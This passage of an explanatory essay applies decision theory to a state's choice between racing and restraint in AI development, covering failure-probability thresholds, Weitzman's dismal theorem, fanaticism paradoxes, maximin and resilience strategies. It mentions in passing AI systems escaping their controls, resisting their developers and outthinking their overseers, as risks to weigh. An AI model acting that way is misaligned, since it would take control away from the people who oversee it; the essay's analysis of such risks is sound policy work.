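The channel for AI incidents reveals little about who is ahead, since a government can report that a system escaped its controls without disclosing how good its best model is. Shared testing would reveal more. Trump told reporters in September that he was "not looking to open it up", CBS News reports. He wanted to protect the American lead, but in a close and decisive race his secrecy could also make a disaster less likely.

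## Why stakes this large resist being put into numbers

Nobody has measured how decisive an AI race would be, or most of the other quantities in this debate. The payoffs in the examples so far, such as 250 for a win, were invented to show how an argument works. A government making a real decision would need estimates, and its choice could depend heavily on them.

Suppose a state must choose between racing and restraint without knowing whether people could control the AI that a race would produce. If they could, racing would bring a lead worth 100, while restraint would mean a loss of 50 because the rival would get ahead. If they could not, racing would end in a disaster, with a loss of 1,000. Restraint would then lose the state nothing, provided the rival, under less pressure, noticed the problem in time and stopped.

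| | Control would succeed | Control would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 100 | −1,000 |
| **Restraint** | −50 | 0 |

Let f be the chance that control would fail and L the cost of the disaster. Racing gains 150 over restraint if control succeeds and loses L if it fails, so racing has the higher expected value when:

**f < 150/(150 + L)**

If a disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, the state should race only if the chance of failure is below 13 per cent, and if the loss would be 10,000, the threshold falls to 1.5 per cent. To use the rule, the state needs to know the chance of failure, f, and the size of the loss, L.

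### No past cases to count

Insurers can work out the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there are no past superintelligences to count. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts it, there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

When an event has no track record, forecasters sometimes use the record of similar events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers animal extinctions, upheavals such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. It argues that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main things a forecaster needs to know. The essay accepts that qualitative insights are possible, but argues that odds are not.

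The record of existing AI models doesn't help much either. Suppose developers had released 100 models without a catastrophe and the next one was just like them. By the usual statistical standard, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. That is low enough to justify racing if a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, but not if it counts as a loss of 10,000. The record would be even less useful if the next model were the first one able to resist its developers, because it would then differ from the earlier models in a way that affects the risk.

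*Dark Speculation* (2025) also points out that analysts cannot list all the catastrophes that might happen and tend to infer future risks only from past experience. An estimate of f that counts only the known ways of losing control will therefore be too low if there are others.

### Estimates that depend on the model

Without a record of past cases, forecasters have to reason from a model of how disaster would happen. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses a model from the article *AI Survival Stories*, in which humanity survives if any one of several safeguards holds. Grossi warns about the limits of "linear" models of risk and argues that someone with no grounds for favouring one outcome over another should put the chance of doom higher than a first calculation suggests.

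The structure of a model can change the answer. Suppose, for example, that a disaster happens only if four safeguards all fail, and that each one, taken alone, has a 50% chance of failing.

| How the failures are related | Chance that all four fail |
|---|---|
| Each is independent of the others | 6% |
| Any number of failures from none to four is equally likely | 20% |
| All four depend on one thing, such as whether governments take the danger seriously | 50% |

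The forecaster has the same opinion of each safeguard in all three rows. But if a disaster counts as a loss of 1,000, the state should race under the first estimate and hold back under the other two.

Grossi distinguishes risk, where people know the odds, from uncertainty, where they do not. Under deep uncertainty, analysts cannot agree on the probabilities, the values or even the model to use. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on a workshop, describes AI catastrophes in similar terms, since experts dispute the structure of the scenarios and the values of the main parameters. Most analyses express this uncertainty through stories and sets of scenarios instead of explicit probabilities. The report says this makes the analyses hard to use for setting risk thresholds or comparing policies.

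Estimates of the prize also depend on models. Sytsma notes that debates about whether an early lead would last often rest on competing intuitions, with no shared framework for testing them. In the RAND exercises that Predd and colleagues ran, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which depended on how they defined AGI. Two officials could therefore read the same intelligence report and recommend different policies because they defined AGI differently.

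Analysts often test a model by changing one number at a time, which can mislead them when the prize and the danger rise together, as Katzke and Futerman argue they do. If the prize in the example grows from 100 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, racing looks worthwhile until the chance of failure reaches 51 per cent. If failure with an AI powerful enough to bring that prize would also be ten times as disastrous, that threshold drops to 9.5 per cent, lower than it was with the smaller prize.

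### Outcomes with no common unit

To score a lost lead at −50 and a ruined civilisation at −1,000, a state has to measure both on one scale. Tan does this by expressing everything people would lose in a disaster as a sum of money. Jones's method could be used to estimate that sum from what people pay to avoid small risks of death. But those people expect the world to carry on without them. Someone who would accept $100,000 for a 1 per cent risk to their own life might refuse any sum for a 1 per cent risk to everyone's, because they want their children to survive. There is even less evidence about what people would pay to keep their country independent.

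Economists also have to decide how to combine the losses of different people. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, shows that society can count a catastrophe as infinitely bad even if no individual does. In some cases, society's valuation depends on the most risk-averse people, however few they are.

The usual economic framework also has trouble with deaths, because it implicitly averages welfare over the people alive. If a disaster killed half of humanity and left the survivors as well off as before, total welfare would fall by half, but the average would not change, so the disaster would count for nothing. Millner prefers to add up how far each person's welfare exceeds a fixed level, which gives catastrophes less weight than the standard approach.

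These choices can matter as much as any fact about AI. Suppose the loss of 1,000 counts only American deaths. Counting everyone in the world equally would raise it to about 25,000 and lower the threshold for racing from 13 to 0.6 per cent.

### The dismal theorem

Even a government that settled on a unit of measurement might find no upper limit to the possible loss. Weitzman (2009) studies this problem for global warming in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* and lists "runaway computer systems" among the few other disasters that might be comparable.

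Weitzman asks how much people should give up now to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. An extra unit matters more when people are poor. On a common assumption, it is worth four times as much if consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much if consumption has fallen to 1 per cent of today's level. The unit's average value over all possible futures therefore depends on how quickly collapses become less likely as they become more severe.

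If the growth of consumption follows a bell curve and economists know how wide it is, the probability shrinks so quickly that the worst futures hardly affect the average. In practice, they have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true curve could be wider than it looks. Allowing for this produces a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes are still rare but much less so. Let y be the size of the fall in consumption on a logarithmic scale. Far out in the tail, the contribution of each possible fall to the average is roughly proportional to:

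**e^(2y)/y^(n + k)**

The numerator is the value of an extra unit to people that poor, and the 2 measures how strongly they dislike risk. The denominator shows how quickly the probability shrinks, where n is the number of observations and k the strength of other knowledge. With more evidence, the denominator stays larger for longer. But the numerator grows exponentially and the denominator only as a power, so the numerator eventually becomes larger and the average is infinite. Weitzman calls this the dismal theorem.

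The result depends on three conditions. People must remain averse to risk however poor they become. The width of the curve must be uncertain, and prior knowledge must not make very large widths vanishingly unlikely. Finally, there must be no limit to how far consumption can fall.

Weitzman knows that a limit removes the infinity, and adds one based on the value of civilisation. Let v be that value as a multiple of consumption per person, and q the chance of extinction. With the same dislike of risk as before, the largest share of consumption worth giving up to remove that chance works out at:

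**qv/(1 + qv)**

Weitzman's example uses a v of 1,000 and a q of 0.5 per cent, which gives 83 per cent. The other rows apply the same formula to different values of v.

| Value of civilisation, as a multiple of consumption per person | Share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a 0.5% chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 100, a typical estimate for one person's life | 33% |
| 250, from Jones's figures for an American life | 56% |
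| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The answers are now all finite, but they range from a third of consumption to almost all of it. Weitzman thinks economists can at best hope to estimate v to within a factor of about ten.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, considers the theorem's conditions too strong. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, people would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small its chance of hitting the Earth, and no real society behaves that way. Nordhaus also doubts that the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version of the theorem, where a lower exponent means a fatter tail, the result requires risk aversion of at least 1 plus the exponent. Data on economic collapses in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007 suggest exponents of roughly 2 to 4. With an exponent of 3, risk aversion would have to be at least 4, which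 is twice the value Weitzman uses and higher than economists normally observe.

Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could prevent the worst outcomes, they would be equally likely whatever a government did and should not affect its choice.

Millner finds most of these criticisms unconvincing. The theorem can include policies, and with a standard estimate of climate damage and one estimate of the tail of the warming distribution, the infinite result returns whenever risk aversion is above 1.5. Millner accepts only the criticism of how the theorem values extreme losses. Economists can choose a formula that keeps those losses finite, but then they have to say how bad a catastrophe is. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-tailed uncertainty in the economics of catastrophic climate change*, answers that different mathematics would have led to similar conclusions.

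Nordhaus's evidence is less helpful for AI. Ice cores can be used to estimate an upper limit on how much the planet could warm, and national accounts show how far economies have fallen in the past, but there is no comparable record for estimating the most damage a superintelligence could do. Weitzman worried less about asteroids than about the climate because astronomers know asteroids' orbits and how often they have struck. AI is more like the climate by that standard, though in 2009 Weitzman considered climate change more worrying than the other possible catastrophes, admitting that this might be "little more than raw intuition".

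An infinite loss would also undermine Tan's argument that a shared disaster cancels out. Tan describes the downside of AGI as unbounded but represents it with a finite number. If the number were infinite, the state would be subtracting infinity from infinity, which is undefined.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Enormous payoffs cause trouble even when they are finite. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the chance of the ticket working by 0.999. Every swap looks worthwhile, but after 50,000 swaps the person has a ticket for an unimaginably long life with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

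Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, it is worth giving up any sure benefit for even a tiny chance of a big enough gain. Under a timid theory, a slightly riskier gamble is sometimes not worth taking, no matter how much bigger the prize is. Under the third kind of theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. They show that the same problem arises with losses. Maximizing expected value is reckless if payoffs have no upper limit and timid if they do.

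A reckless state could justify almost any choice by assigning a tiny probability to an enormous gain or loss. Suppose the chance of failure in the example is 20 per cent and disaster is worth −1,000. Racing is then worth −120 and restraint −40, so the state should hold back. If an adviser adds a one-in-a-million chance that racing brings a prize of 1 billion, perhaps because the winner's descendants settle the galaxy, the value of racing rises by 1,000 and the state should race. If another adviser adds a one-in-a-million chance that racing brings a loss of 2 billion, the state should hold back again. Neither adviser has evidence for these probabilities that the other could check.

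Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* that ignoring such small chances leads to worse problems than taking them into account. People who reject fanaticism, which here means much the same as recklessness, must turn down attractive trades. They may also have to let their decisions depend on remote events they cannot affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. Wilkinson distrusts the intuition against fanaticism too, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance.

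In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) agrees that a blanket rejection of fanaticism is untenable. But according to a forum post titled *Summary*, Tarsney has not argued for fanaticism and suggests that a person's preferences may leave some of these gambles unranked. A government might find it reasonable to leave them unranked but would still have to choose.

Most arguments about loss of control do not depend on such tiny probabilities, since AI researchers typically put the chance at 5 or 10 per cent. People take smaller risks than that seriously in ordinary life. The paradox applies mainly to arguments that use the size of a payoff to make up for having almost no reason to expect it, as with the infinite prize in the "jackpot jinx".

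### Choosing without probabilities

A state that cannot estimate f could use maximin, which does not require it. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the original example, the worst outcome is −1,000 for racing and −50 for restraint, so the state holds back.

Under minimax regret, the state picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse off it ends up than if it had made the best choice. The maximum regret is 150 for holding back, if control would have succeeded, and 1,000 for racing, if control fails. The state therefore chooses restraint again.

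Maximin ranks options only by their worst outcomes, so it would favour restraint even if racing were worth a million and almost certainly safe. The result also depends on which worst case a government has in mind. A government that expected restraint to end in conquest, and valued that at −2,000, would race. MIRI likewise says that deep uncertainty "cuts both ways", since it could encourage either caution or pre-emptive risk-taking. Minimax regret takes gains into account and doesn't require probabilities, but it still needs payoffs on a common scale.

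The example has assumed that the rival would stop in time. Suppose instead that it will race no matter what the state does, and that if control fails, the disaster happens anyway. Restraint then also yields −1,000 if control fails.

| Rule | If the rival would stop in time | If the rival races regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Race if f is below 13% | Race, unless failure is certain |
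| Maximin | Hold back | A tie at −1,000, which the next-worst outcome settles in favour of racing |
| Minimax regret | Hold back | Race |

Racing is now the better choice under every rule, because it is better by 150 if control succeeds and no worse if it fails. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice, as in Tan's model. Nordhaus makes the same point about outcomes that no policy can prevent.

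The result changes if restraint prevents even a small share of disasters. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses while its rival races avoids 2.7 of the 15 percentage points of risk, or about 18 per cent. If restraint prevented the same share of disasters in the example, the state should race only when the chance of failure was below 45 per cent, or below 8 per cent if the loss from disaster were 10,000. Estimating how much restraint would reduce the danger may therefore be more useful than arguing over which decision rule to adopt.

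### Policies that need fewer numbers

Analysts who model the race mostly avoid these problems by calculating break-even thresholds. In the example, the two options are equally good when the chance of failure is 13 per cent, so a government only needs to know whether the chance is higher or lower than that. Abraham and colleagues designed their RAND model to be "mathematically neutral", so that people with different views of the prize and the danger could compare strategies using their own estimates. But the threshold depends on the payoffs, so an analyst who calculates it for only one value of L hides the disagreement about L.

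Other analysts, including Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, only rank the outcomes. A ranking is enough when one option is at least as good as the others in every case, which is true of racing if the rival will race regardless. In the original example, racing is better if control succeeds and worse if it fails, so a ranking is not enough to decide whether to race.

CSET's *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* recommends replacing a single probability with two measures: belief, the degree to which the evidence supports a claim, and plausibility, the degree to which the evidence leaves it possible. If the evidence gives 5 per cent support to the claim that control would fail and 60 per cent to the claim that it would succeed, failure has a belief of 5 per cent and a plausibility of 40 per cent. The 35 points between them represent ignorance. Since the 13 per cent threshold falls within that range, the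 evidence does not settle whether to race, a fact that an average of experts' guesses could conceal.

In robust decision-making, a method that RAND researchers helped develop, analysts start with the policies and test each one against many plausible futures. They look for the conditions in which it fails, then revise it. They want a policy that does acceptably well in most of the futures, even if it is the best in few of them.

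Suppose the state in the example has a third option: to develop AI more slowly and prepare for trouble. Its payoff is 0 if control succeeds and −100 if control fails. This option has the highest expected value when the chance of failure is between 10 and 33 per cent. If a racing state's payoff from disaster is −10,000, that range widens to 1 to 33 per cent. Preparation also has the smallest maximum regret, at 100. A government could therefore choose it without knowing much about the probability or size of the disaster.

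Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, apply similar reasoning to the United States. They want the country to avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, rather than try to win the race or slow it. Their strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. The resilience and defences they recommend would be useful whether AGI brought dominance or a brief advantage. Jackson also argues for resilience, using the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that complex technologies will sometimes fail however carefully people run them.

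Such a strategy depends on how well it protects against damage. If preparation did nothing to limit the damage from an uncontrolled superintelligence, it would yield 0 if control succeeded and −1,000 if it failed, and racing would be better unless failure was certain. AGI Rideout seems strongest against a hostile country with better AI and weaker against loss of control, because it does not restrict how fast anyone develops AI, and defences built against an army may not stop a system that can outthink the people running them.

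### The case for rough numbers

Weitzman's theorem gives the best reason to distrust these calculations, but Weitzman still thinks cost-benefit analysis can "reveal useful information". He warns against treating a small and uncertain probability as zero. A government makes this mistake if it leaves loss of control out of its calculation because nobody can estimate the risk.

The decision to race depends on a probability of failure even if the leader declines to name one. A leader who puts the loss from disaster at 10,000, expects the rival to stop in time and races anyway is acting as though the chance of failure were below 1.5 per cent. Stating that figure lets other people ask what evidence supports it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* used numbers for the same purpose when it showed that a pause does not require a 50 per cent chance of doom.

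Officials could mistake a guess for a measurement, especially when it is given to a decimal place. But an estimate too rough to be a forecast can still be good enough to settle a particular choice. If disaster costs 100,000, racing is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster is below 0.15 per cent. The sceptics in the 2023 debate put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 0.12 per cent, so they should favour racing, while the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent strongly favours restraint. If disaster costs 1 million, the threshold falls to 0.015 per cent, and both groups should favour restraint even though their estimates differ by a factor of more than 150. The two groups would therefore do better to discuss how bad the disaster would be than how probable it is. If the rival will race regardless and restraint would prevent nothing, neither the probability nor the severity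 of disaster affects the choice, and the state should put its effort into finding out whether the rival could be persuaded to stop.
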